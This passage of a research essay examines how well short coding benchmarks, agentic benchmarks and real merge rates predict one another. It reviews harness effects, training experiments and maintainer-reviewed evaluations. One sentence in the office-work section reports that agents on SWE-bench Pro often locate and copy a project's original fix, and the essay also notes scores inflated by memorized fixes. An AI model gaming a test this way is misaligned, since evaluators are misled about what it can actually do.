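The margins of error are under three points where the leaderboard lists them, so chance can't explain a gap of almost 22 points. The lowest score comes from the harness made by Anthropic, which also developed the model. Gorinova and colleagues also cite reports that Claude Opus 4.5 gained or lost 4 to 10 points on SWE-bench Verified when testers switched between a standard harness and a custom one. Their company, Tessl, makes tools for coding agents and benefits if buyers consider more than the model, but the leaderboard scores are public.

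How much this weakens a correlation again depends on how much the models differ. The nine scores have a standard deviation of 6.7 points. Suppose a study ran each model in a randomly chosen harness, and the choice of harness shifted scores by about that much. The finished models of Yu and colleagues have a standard deviation of 23 points on Terminal-Bench, so the harnesses would account for less than a tenth of the variance, and a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as about 0.86. Among leading models whose real abilities had a standard deviation of five points, it would appear as about 0.54. Someone comparing the latest models by their published scores could easily find a correlation that is weak mostly because the harnesses differ.

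Even the same model in the same harness can get different scores. Gorinova and colleagues cite the company AI21, which found in more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs that the computing resources given to each run and the random seed both affected the success rate. In Yu and colleagues' tests of the decisive step, one checkpoint scored zero because an overloaded server rejected its requests and their software recorded the missing answers as failed attempts. The checkpoint scored 34.7% when they reran it properly.

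Running all models in one harness, as the Center for AI Safety does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, may still favor the models that harness suits best. Fan and colleagues, cited by Gorinova and colleagues, concluded that a harness's effectiveness depends on how well it fits the model. In an extreme example from AstaBench, GPT-5 had both the highest and the lowest score on SUPER-Expert, depending on the harness. Comparing models fairly would require running each one in several harnesses and averaging the results.

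Using the same harness for every model doesn't eliminate the disagreement either. Song and colleagues ran all 14 of their models with OpenHands, and scores on their 100 inexpensive questions still had a correlation of only ρ = 0.67 with scores on SWE-bench Verified.

Whether the harness is a source of error depends on what the buyer wants to know. A company that will use Claude Code needs the score in Claude Code, and the other eight scores are irrelevant to it. For that company, a short test of the model alone leaves out the harness, which is part of the product, and better measurement can't fix that omission.

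### What agentic benchmarks are supposed to measure

The same difficulty arises with the tasks. Scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench correlate at ρ = 0.83 across the ten models in Yu and colleagues' study. The disagreement is error if both benchmarks are meant to measure general skill as a coding agent, but it may be a real difference between skills if one measures repairing software and the other using a command line. For example, Kimi-K2 ranks fourth on SWE-bench Verified and eighth on Terminal-Bench, and could be better at repairing software than at using a command line.

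In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) examined the publications that introduced the nine benchmarks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had used to present Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. A construct is a quality that can't be observed directly, such as programming ability, and a test has construct validity if its scores reflect that quality. One benchmark had too little documentation to assess. Of the other eight, only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual came with an explicit statement of the ability they were meant to measure. For the other six, Berndt and colleagues had to infer the ability from the tasks.

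Seven of the eight benchmarks report the share of tasks passed, and a few also score code quality. Berndt and colleagues argue that a pass rate supports claims about software engineering in general only if the tasks cover it, and most benchmarks leave out activities such as system design and code review. Information that would help explain the scores is also often missing. Of the seven benchmarks whose task data the team could examine, only two give the difficulty of each task.

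They call the study preliminary and do not conclude that any of the benchmarks is invalid. They did not check how the benchmarks' makers had validated their tests, so some of the missing evidence may exist. They would want evidence of how many separate abilities the tasks measure, whether the scores predict related outcomes, and how stable the scores are. The attenuation formula requires the last of these.

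### How much disagreement is left

No reliabilities have been published for these tests, so this estimate uses pessimistic guesses. If all the disagreement between SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench is error, SWE-bench Verified has a reliability of 0.83. Assuming a reliability of 0.8 for each short test, we can estimate the true correlations by dividing the observed ones by √(0.83 × 0.8), or 0.81.

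LiveCodeBench's correlation with SWE-bench Verified then rises from 0.46 to 0.56, and MBPP's from 0.09 to 0.11. HumanEval's remains negative, and the top of its 95% interval rises only from 0.31 to 0.38. RepoBench's comes out at 1.02, but a correlation can't exceed 1, so these guesses probably exaggerate the errors, at least for RepoBench. Random error of this size could account for a modest part of LiveCodeBench's shortfall but almost none of HumanEval's or MBPP's. To raise those two correlations substantially, better measurement would have to remove systematic errors, such as those that arise when some models saw more of the problems during training than others did.

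For leading models, measurement errors could account for most of the disagreement between single-step and agentic benchmarks. These models' scores on the older single-step tests differ by little more than chance would produce, and changing the harness or including a few memorized bug fixes can shift an agentic score by more than the gap between competing models. A weak correlation among these models is therefore poor evidence that the two kinds of test measure different abilities, though it isn't evidence that they measure the same one.

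Some of the missing evidence would take little work to produce. A tester with results for each task can estimate a benchmark's reliability by splitting it into random halves and checking how well the scores on the two halves agree. OpenAI has the labels needed to rescore models on only the sound tasks of SWE-bench Verified and Pro, but as Ganhotra points out, it has not published them. Running the same finished models on fresh short problems and on sound agentic tasks, several times and in several harnesses, would be expensive. If the correlation stayed low after that, measurement error would no longer be a plausible explanation.

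## Whether training on isolated tasks makes better agents

Training experiments give stronger evidence about whether training on short problems makes better agents, because they change one thing in one model. A correlation across models can't establish whether it does.

### What a clean experiment needs

The simplest design compares two copies of the same model, one trained on short problems and the other on the same amount of unrelated text. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

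| | Short test | Agentic test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% |
| After short problems | 85% | 14% |
| After unrelated text | 61% | 13% |

The second copy gained three points without the short problems, so they account for only one of the first copy's four points of agentic improvement. With only the first copy, the developer would attribute all four points to the short problems. To trust a one-point difference, the developer would also have to repeat the training several times, since the same recipe produces a slightly different model each time.

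A model without agent training may also fail for trivial reasons, like the base checkpoints that scored zero on SWE-bench Verified, and better knowledge of code would then not change its score. The developer can avoid this by giving both copies the same small amount of agent training at the end. Each experiment below lacks at least one part of this design.

### What a few hundred agent runs changed

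*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced 2,438 real repair tasks that agents can practise on, drawn from 11 Python projects that are not in SWE-bench. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the tasks, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes to imitate 491 of the successful trajectories. The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands harness. "Stuck" means that the agent repeated the same action three times in a row.

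| Model size (parameters) | Solved before | Solved after | Stuck before | Stuck after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.8% | 10.6% | 39.6% | 21.0% |
| 14 billion | 4.0% | 16.4% | 32.1% | 21.3% |
| 32 billion | 7.0% | 20.6% | 29.4% | 23.8% |

These scores are very low by today's standards, but the largest model could already write many missing methods (functions that belong to a class). In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) removed single methods from Django, a web framework, and asked the same model to write each one from a description and the rest of the file. It got 64.1% right, with one answer per method. As an agent, it solved only 7% of SWE-bench Verified, even though 46% of that benchmark's tasks come from Django. The 64.1% may overstate the model's ability, since Django's code is public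 and much of it was probably in the training data.

The 491 trajectories contain about nine million tokens, too few to teach a model much about programming, so they more likely taught it to use what it already knew. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 mostly easier tasks, the 32-billion-parameter model before this training solved 3.0% in OpenHands but 19.0% in MoatlessTools, a harness that prescribes the stages of a repair. Training raised its OpenHands score to 15.3%, so changing the harness helped slightly more than training did.

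The benefit extended to repairs that differed from those in the training set. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) found that the repairs in SWE-bench Verified and in a subset of SWE-Gym differ in how widely they spread across a project, how much code they add and how central the affected code is.

### Agent training and short tests

Pan and colleagues did not report whether the training also raised single-step scores. Shibaev and colleagues tested this on seven public models that other teams had trained on agents' repairs. Four of them started from the same Qwen2.5-Coder model with 32 billion parameters:

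| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Write a Django method | Repair a Django method | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agent training | 7.0% | 64.1% | 47.4% | 28.2% |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | 34.4% | 67.4% | 40.7% | 29.6% |
| OpenHands LM 32B | 37.2% | 66.6% | 13.9% | 25.8% |
| Skywork-SWE | 38.0% | 68.8% | 41.8% | 27.3% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 40.2% | 66.6% | 40.1% | 25.2% |

Agentic scores on SWE-bench rose by 27 to 33 points, while LiveCodeBench scores changed by at most three. Each model's developers reported its SWE-bench score, and they did not all use the same harness. But Skywork-SWE and OpenHands LM used OpenHands, like the original model, and still gained at least 30 points. A single-step benchmark can therefore miss a large improvement in agent performance.

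All four models got worse even at the repair test, which is close to the content of SWE-bench. The test gives the model a file with one damaged method and the resulting error report, and the model has to correct the method in a single answer. OpenHands LM declined the most, partly because it sometimes ignored the instructions about how to answer. Across all seven models and four single-step tests, there were ten improvements and 18 declines, many of them small enough to be chance.

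Shibaev and colleagues conclude that a gain on SWE-bench is not enough evidence of a gain in general coding ability. They also trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models separately on writing, completing and repairing Django methods. Every model improved on the task it was trained on, by 5 to 23 points, but results on the other tests improved in only five of 18 cases. Training the 32-billion-parameter model to complete half-written methods raised its score on that task from 60.2% to 74.7% but lowered its repair score from 47.4% to 24.5%.

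Shibaev and colleagues did not run these models as agents, so their experiment doesn't directly show whether training on isolated tasks makes better agents. But if practice on one short task doesn't help with another in the same project, it is unlikely to help much with a whole repair. They used one ordinary training recipe and did not try to optimize it, so a more varied set of short tasks might transfer better.

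### Kimi-Dev and practice on separate skills

The closest thing to the clean experiment is *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers first trained a model for a fixed workflow that splits a repair into single prompts. One prompt asks which files need changing, and another supplies those files and asks for the edit. Two similar prompts produce a test that reproduces the bug. The model never decides what to do next. Starting from the base checkpoint Qwen2.5-72B, the training had three stages:

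1. In mid-training, the model read about 150 billion tokens, mostly about real changes to projects on GitHub.
2. In the "cold start", it imitated reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written while finding files and editing code.
3. In reinforcement learning, it practised only the editing prompts, by trial and error. A patch earned a reward if it passed the project's tests, and a test earned one if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code.

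In the workflow, the finished model solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one patch and one test per task. It reached 60.4% when it wrote 40 of each and submitted the patch that did best on those tests.

Yang and colleagues then turned the model into an agent by training it to imitate up to 5,016 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To measure what each earlier stage contributed, they gave the same agent training to the base checkpoint and to the versions saved after each stage. The fully trained version needed 100 trajectories to match the best score the base checkpoint reached with any number of them. The mid-trained version at first scored lower than the two later ones, but scored about the same after 200 trajectories.

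The isolated practice mainly improved the agents' first attempt at a fix. Yang and colleagues used another language model to find the moment when each agent had finished its first edit but not yet tested it, and checked whether the patch would have passed. They ran the 500 tasks three times, which gives 1,500 runs per agent:

| Agent made from | First edit correct | Solved by the end |
|---|---|---|
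| Base checkpoint | 484 (32%) | 578 (39%) |
| Version after all three stages | 605 (40%) | 718 (48%) |

The fully trained version solved 140 more runs than the base checkpoint, and it was already ahead by 121 at the first edit. Recovery from a failed first edit improved less. After that edit, the number of solved runs rose by an amount equal to 9% of the remaining failures for the base checkpoint and 13% for the trained version.

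One task shows why an agent may still need an environment. In SymPy, a mathematics library, objects had gained an attribute they shouldn't have, because one of their parent classes lacked a declaration. In the fixed workflow, the model never picked the correct file in 40 attempts. As an agent, it ran a script and saw that its first fix had failed. It then listed all the parent classes, found the one without the declaration and corrected it. Agents made from the three earlier versions also saw that their fixes had failed but never found the right file.

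However, the experiment has a serious confound because the mid-training data included simulated runs in which an agent searches and edits files but can't execute them. These runs total about ten billion tokens and were used four times, so they account for roughly 40 of the 150 billion tokens. Since the mid-trained version did about as well as the later ones after 200 trajectories, much of the benefit may come from this early agent practice. The experiment also had no control trained on the same amount of ordinary code.

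The later stages had no simulated runs, so they are better evidence for isolated practice. With a higher limit on the number of steps, the agent from the mid-trained version stopped improving at about 60 steps, while the one from the final version was still solving more tasks after 70. Practice in reasoning about single edits may therefore help an agent make progress over more steps. But these prompts contain whole files from real projects, so they are much more like RepoBench than HumanEval. On two other sets of repairs, the base checkpoint also came close to the trained versions after all of them received more agent training, so such training can make up at least part of the advantage.

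### Reinforcement learning on competition problems

Many developers now train models to reason at length by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the company DeepSeek, gives scores for four successive versions of one model:

| Version | Latest training | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev1 | Examples of reasoning | 57.5% | 39.6% |
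| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 63.5% | 44.6% |
| Dev3 | Examples of reasoning, writing and software engineering | 64.6% | 45.6% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 65.9% | 49.2% |

The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is the most useful comparison because it isolates the effect of the reasoning practice, which raised LiveCodeBench by 6.0 points and SWE-bench Verified by 5.0. But the two scores don't always rise together. R1-Zero, trained from the same base checkpoint by reinforcement learning alone, scored 7.5 points lower than Dev1 on LiveCodeBench and 3.6 points higher on SWE-bench Verified.

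DeepSeek reports that R1 is not a "huge improvement" on software-engineering benchmarks over V3, its model without R1's reasoning training. The company says it did little reinforcement learning on software-engineering tasks because they take too long to check.

Yang and colleagues list R1's 49.2% among results from fixed workflows, and DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 could not use tools. The gain therefore shows that practice on short problems can improve repairs when the steps are set in advance, but not that R1 became a better agent.

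*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also uses a fixed workflow for SWE-bench Verified. It compares two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. Both learned from the same reasoning examples, and one also learned from answers without reasoning. Both scored 56.7% on the newer edition of LiveCodeBench, but on SWE-bench Verified the version with the extra examples scored 26.1% and the other scored 30.2%. The developers then used separate stages of reinforcement learning for short programming problems and for software repairs, so they evidently did not expect training on short problems to be enough.

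The 2026 results from Shibaev and colleagues allow a comparison with real agents. Qwen3-32B, which can reason before it answers, scored 61.0% on LiveCodeBench, and the older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 28.2%. As agents on SWE-bench Verified, they scored 23.0% and 7.0%. After agent training, the model built on Qwen3 scored 42.2%, and the four built on Qwen2.5-Coder scored between 34.4% and 40.2%. Qwen3's lead was about 33 points on competition problems, but only two to eight points between trained agents. This is only suggestive, because the two families differ in much besides reasoning and the agent training differed too.

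### Office work that improved software repair

If agent work needs habits that apply to any long task, training on tasks outside software engineering should also improve coding agents. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, using 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. One task might be deciding which software subscriptions a company should renew. Qwen3.5-122B was first trained to imitate 3,000 successful trajectories from Kimi K2.6, then trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning.

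Its behaviour on SWE-bench Pro changed as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Runs with at least one formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Share of retrieved text it had already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Average number of lines added | 416 | 112 |

After training, the model solved 77 tasks it had previously failed and failed about 35 it had previously solved. A split that uneven would be very unlikely if the two versions were equally good. In one task, the model had to replace an old piece of a chat program's interface. The untrained version checked that its new functions were available but left other code calling the old ones. The trained version searched for those calls and updated them.

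Since none of the training tasks involved software engineering, the improvement probably comes from better habits, such as checking work and keeping track of what the agent has already read. But Ritchie and colleagues trained only one model, once, and did not compare training on office tasks with an equal amount of training on software tasks. The habits could also come from imitating Kimi K2.6 rather than from the tasks themselves. Agents on SWE-bench Pro also often find the original fix in a project's history, so a model that searches better may also be better at finding fixes to copy. The researchers work for Surge AI, which produces training tasks of this kind.

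### Why agents may need both kinds of practice

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026), also from Surge AI, examined what a much stronger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, still lacked. When the model failed a task on DeepSWE, its patch typically passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. It could usually write most of the code but missed a requirement or relied on an unchecked assumption.

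Reinforcement learning on 1,700 agentic coding tasks raised a model's score on DeepSWE from 31.0% to 43.4%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, in a harness that the training had not used, the score rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. The typical DeepSWE run shortened from 150 steps to 98. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned how to finish work more than it gained new knowledge. They ran no single-step tests, so they can't show that its knowledge of code stayed the same.

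The reward they used makes this explanation plausible:

$$R = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{new requirements met}}{\text{all new requirements}} & \text{if every existing test still passes} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A patch that meets 3 of 12 requirements scores 0.25, but one that meets all 12 and breaks a single existing feature scores 0. Competition problems have no existing features to break, so training on them can't teach an agent to avoid doing so.

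Short problems could still matter by making agent training possible. In this type of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, and the training favours what it did in the better attempts. If a task simply counts as passed or failed, the model learns nothing when all the attempts have the same result. With eight attempts and a success rate of q, the chance of that is

$$q^8 + (1-q)^8$$

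If a model succeeds 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that eight attempts at a task will all fail. The chance is 66% if it succeeds 5% of the time and 43% at 10%. Partial credit helps, but a model still needs some successes to learn from. Ritchie and colleagues' model so rarely completed an office task that they first trained it to imitate another agent. Training on separate skills might also prepare a model for reinforcement learning, since it improved first edits in Kimi-Dev. But Yang and colleagues trained their agents only by imitation, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on separate skills first would also gain more from reinforcement learning.

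## Whether agentic scores predict work outside benchmarks

A short test that predicts SWE-bench scores helps a buyer only if SWE-bench scores predict real work. Agentic benchmarks still leave out parts of a real job, because somebody has already decided what needs doing and written it down, a program can grade the result, and no colleague has to maintain the code afterwards.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

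Everyday use doesn't easily show which model works better, because different people use different models for different tasks. On GitHub, a developer proposes a change to a project by opening a "pull request", and merging it adds the change. On seven Wednesdays in July and August 2026, developers merged 91.7% of the pull requests that named Claude Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Claude Fable 5, although Fable 5 scores higher on benchmarks. Most of this gap came from who used each model and where. When *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points, which could be chance.

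A US export-control directive made a better comparison possible. It cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, and customers did not get it back until 1 July. During those 19 days, its users mostly switched to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports SWE-bench Pro scores of 80.0% for Fable 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8, a difference of 10.8 points.

Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, can add a line naming the model to a pull request. Hua used these lines to find 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days, and 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

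The method is called difference-in-differences. A fall in the merge rate during the suspension could come from losing Fable 5 or from anything else that happened in June. The second group went through the same June without losing a model, so subtracting its change should leave only the effect of Fable 5. With invented figures:

| | Fable 5 available | Fable 5 suspended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
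| Fable 5 users | 94% | 91% | 3 points |
| Opus 4.8 users | 93% | 92% | 1 point |

The estimated effect is 3 − 1 = 2 points. This is correct only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the suspension.

Hua applied the idea to individual pull requests with a formula that can be written as

$$M = a_i + d_t + b_0 B + b_1 F + b_2 R + e$$

M is 1 if a pull request that developer i opened on day t was merged within seven days, and 0 otherwise. The a term is the developer's usual merge rate, d covers whatever affected everyone that day, and e is the remaining error. B, F and R apply only to pull requests from the 297 Fable 5 users. B is 1 for those from before the release, F is 1 for those from the first three days, and R is 1 for those from the two weeks after the model came back. Otherwise they are 0. The suspension has no term, so each b measures the difference between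 one of the other periods and the suspension. The effect of having Fable 5 is the average of b₁ and b₂.

That average was +1.4 points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the effect could be zero. As a check, the coefficient b₀ compares two periods in which nobody had Fable 5. It should be close to zero, but it was −2.6 (−6.2 to +1.1). Chance could explain this, but it also shows how hard it is to detect an effect of one or two points with these data.

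Developers with access to Fable 5 used it in 82% of their pull requests in the first three days but in only 27% after it came back. For pull requests that used it, Hua estimates an effect of +2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0).

Even a real advantage could hardly have changed the merge rate by much more than Hua estimated. Fable 5 failed 20.0% of SWE-bench Pro tasks and Opus 4.8 failed 30.8%, so Fable 5 failed about a third fewer. During the suspension, the 297 developers left about 8% of their pull requests unmerged. If a better model reduced that share by a third, the merge rate would rise by a little under three points, which is almost exactly Hua's estimate. The suspension therefore can't distinguish a benchmark lead that carries over fully from one that doesn't carry over at all.

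### Five upgrades

Hua's other, more precise analysis follows developers who moved to a new Claude model when it came out and compares their pull requests in the week before with those in the week after. The five upgrades in the main analysis cover 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests.

| Upgrade | Gain on SWE-bench Pro, points | Change in merge rate, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
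| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |

Together they give a change of −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). The same rough calculation as before, with 5% of pull requests unmerged at the start, predicts a rise of about 1.4 points if the benchmark gains had carried over, which is outside that interval. But the developers chose when to switch, and other things changed in the same weeks. For example, a fault in Claude Code lowered its quality just after the release of Opus 4.7. Subtracting the change among developers who did not switch gives −1.1 (−3.1 to +0.9). Also weighting every developer equally gives 0.0 (−2.5 to +2.5), an interval that includes the predicted rise.

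Other measures did not clearly improve either. Developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who did not (−4.9% to +10.2%). The share of pull requests that failed an automated check, such as a project's own tests, rose by 0.3 percentage points (−1.4 to +2.0).

### What a merge can measure

A serious objection to Hua's study is that the merge rate had little room to rise. Before the upgrades, developers already merged 95.0% of their pull requests within a week. Hua also looked at developers with at least one unmerged pull request in the week before, whose merge rate had more room to rise. Their rate changed by −1.3 points compared with similar developers who did not switch, but the interval runs from −6.9 to +4.3.

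Merging is also weak evidence of quality in these data, because it mostly shows that developers were satisfied with their own changes. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers merged their own 95% of the time, and in 90% of cases no other account had approved the change. The typical pull request was open for less than half an hour.

The developer may also have done much of the work needed to get the pull request merged. When an agent makes a mistake, the developer can point it out and ask again before opening the pull request. A weaker model would then lead to the same merge but take more of the developer's time, which Hua could not measure. The weekly count of merged pull requests should partly reflect lost time, but its interval is so wide that a 10% gain could go undetected.

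Hua's explanation is that developers hand over tasks the older model could already do. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, more than half said they could fully hand off at most a fifth of their work. The pull request descriptions show no sign that developers gave the new models harder tasks. If Hua is right, SWE-bench Pro could measure a real difference in skills that ordinary use rarely requires, although faulty tasks in the benchmark may also account for some of the difference in scores.

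Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description, so the sample may be unusual, although its merge rate is close to that of other Claude Code pull requests. The study is good evidence that ten more points on SWE-bench Pro is unlikely to change how much work people finish when they supervise an agent on everyday tasks. It is much weaker evidence about agents that work alone on hard tasks, because the developers rarely used them that way.

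### Maintainers as markers

Standards are higher when someone other than the author decides whether to accept a change. In a study published in March 2026, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench patches that pass the tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They were told to ignore missing tests, which a real reviewer might have objected to.

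Maintainers are not always consistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to adjust for this, so an acceptance rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. The models' adjusted scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than their SWE-bench scores.

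The size of this gap varied between models, which matters to someone choosing between them. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of tasks with a passing patch rose substantially, but the share with an acceptable patch hardly rose, because many of the new passing patches had poor code quality. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mainly improved code quality. A buyer who looked only at SWE-bench would have overestimated the improvement in Opus 4 and underestimated the improvement in Sonnet 4.5.

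METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The models are also old. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% in December 2025 to 97% in September 2026, according to *SLR-Eval* (2026), so maintainers might judge patches from newer models differently.

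In an August 2025 study by METR, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own, while three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of these four, so the agent had still done a good part of the work.

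The sample is tiny, the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually strict standards. But the faults would be easy to miss with a benchmark like SWE-bench, which tests whether the code works, not whether the next developer can understand it.

Newer benchmarks try to mark for this as well. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, which has 100 tasks, gives each agent a "basic" and a stricter "tasteful" success rate:

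| Model | Basic | Tasteful |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9% | 34.7% |

All three models lose a little over a third of their successes, and their order stays the same. Testing only for correct behaviour would have overstated how much finished work to expect from these models, but it would not have changed which one looked best. Their scores are close, though, so this is weak evidence that the two measures always rank models the same way.

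### Benchmark gains and user ratings

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, asked users to rate agents. On a website that runs the OpenHands harness, they randomly assigned each conversation one of two models and let users give up to five stars when the agent stopped. The project covered about 15,000 users, but only about 5% of sessions got a rating, so Chen and colleagues trained a statistical model to estimate the missing ratings from signs such as the tone of a user's messages.

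Users were about 6% more satisfied with Claude Sonnet 4 than with its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 8% less satisfied with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 had the better score on six of seven related agentic benchmarks. The table shows how it compared with Claude Sonnet 4 on each kind of task:

| Kind of task | Benchmark difference | Rating difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing automated build and test runs | +28.9% | +24.1% |
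| Writing tests | +21.8% | +4.0% |
| Writing a program from scratch | +19.0% | −17.9% |
| Fixing vaguely described faults | +15.8% | −6.1% |
| Research on the web | +14.6% | −7.8% |
| Fixing clearly described faults | +1.8% | +7.5% |
| Administrative work | −0.8% | −4.6% |

Chen and colleagues also calculated, for each pair of models, the correlation between changes in benchmark scores and changes in ratings across the seven kinds of task. For the two Claude models it was 0.66. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, the paper's text gives −0.11 and its table gives −0.18, but the figures above produce about +0.30. The discrepancy hardly matters, because seven kinds of task are too few to show that benchmarks predicted changes in ratings for one pair but not the other. Fisher's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.18 to 0.94 for the correlation of 0.66, and −0.80 to 0.70 for the correlation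 of −0.11.

The overall preference for Claude Sonnet 4 is better evidence because users were randomly assigned a model. It shows that a higher score on most benchmarks doesn't guarantee more satisfied users. However, satisfaction isn't the same as finished work, and it correlated only weakly (0.12) with whether the agent's code was pushed to a shared repository. Users were also present throughout, sending ten messages in a typical session, so they may have preferred a model that was pleasant to work with over one that would have done better alone.

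### Harder benchmarks separate the leading models again

If existing benchmarks miss part of the job, benchmark makers can add it. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would accept a patch. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. The maintainer lists criteria for each task and marks as blockers those a patch must meet to be merged. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch earns a weighted share of the points for criteria such as readable code and useful tests.

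In one task, the agent must create a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to standard error. The user sees the same text, but if a developer later changes the function to send warnings somewhere else, the remaining lines will still go to standard error. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero, though it would have passed a test of the program's output.

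In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By the autumn, several models had reached about 50%, and Cognition released a harder version. The reference solutions in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. Six models have scores on both versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
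| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The range of scores grew from less than 8 points to almost 22. The rank correlation between the versions is 0.66, and it is below 1 only because SWE-2 dropped from third place to last. SWE-2 is Cognition's own model, so the company at least did not design the new version to favor it. SWE-2 may have dropped because its training suited the older tasks better than the newer ones.

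Terminal-Bench shows the same pattern. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that SWE-2 scored 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 91.4%. On Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two models look about equal on version 2.1, just as the best AstaBench agents do on DS-1000. An agentic benchmark can therefore stop predicting performance on harder agentic work for the same reason that a short test does.

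Some of these differences may come from the harness. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page notes that the models run in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin. Maintainers wrote FrontierCode's criteria, but automatic tests and a language model apply them, so a high score is only a prediction of what a maintainer would decide.

### Finding out what colleagues want

FrontierCode gives the agent a brief description of what to build. In the benchmark that Xuan (2026) introduces in *SWE-CoWork*, the agent has to find this out by asking colleagues. Each of the 101 assignments uses a different real repository and is set in a simulated company, where a program plays the agent's 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a handover note. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, the note averages just over 200 words, and the requirements for a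 typical assignment are spread over six colleagues. The requirements may also contradict one another. The agent has to ask the right people, write the code, test it and hand it over.

The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed only eight and seven of the 101 assignments, respectively. The Russian news report *В бенчмарке SWE-CoWork агенты не смогли выполнить и 8% реальных задач* (2026) puts all the other models between 0% and 1%. Completion rates are almost useless for comparing those nine, since nearly all of them are close to zero.

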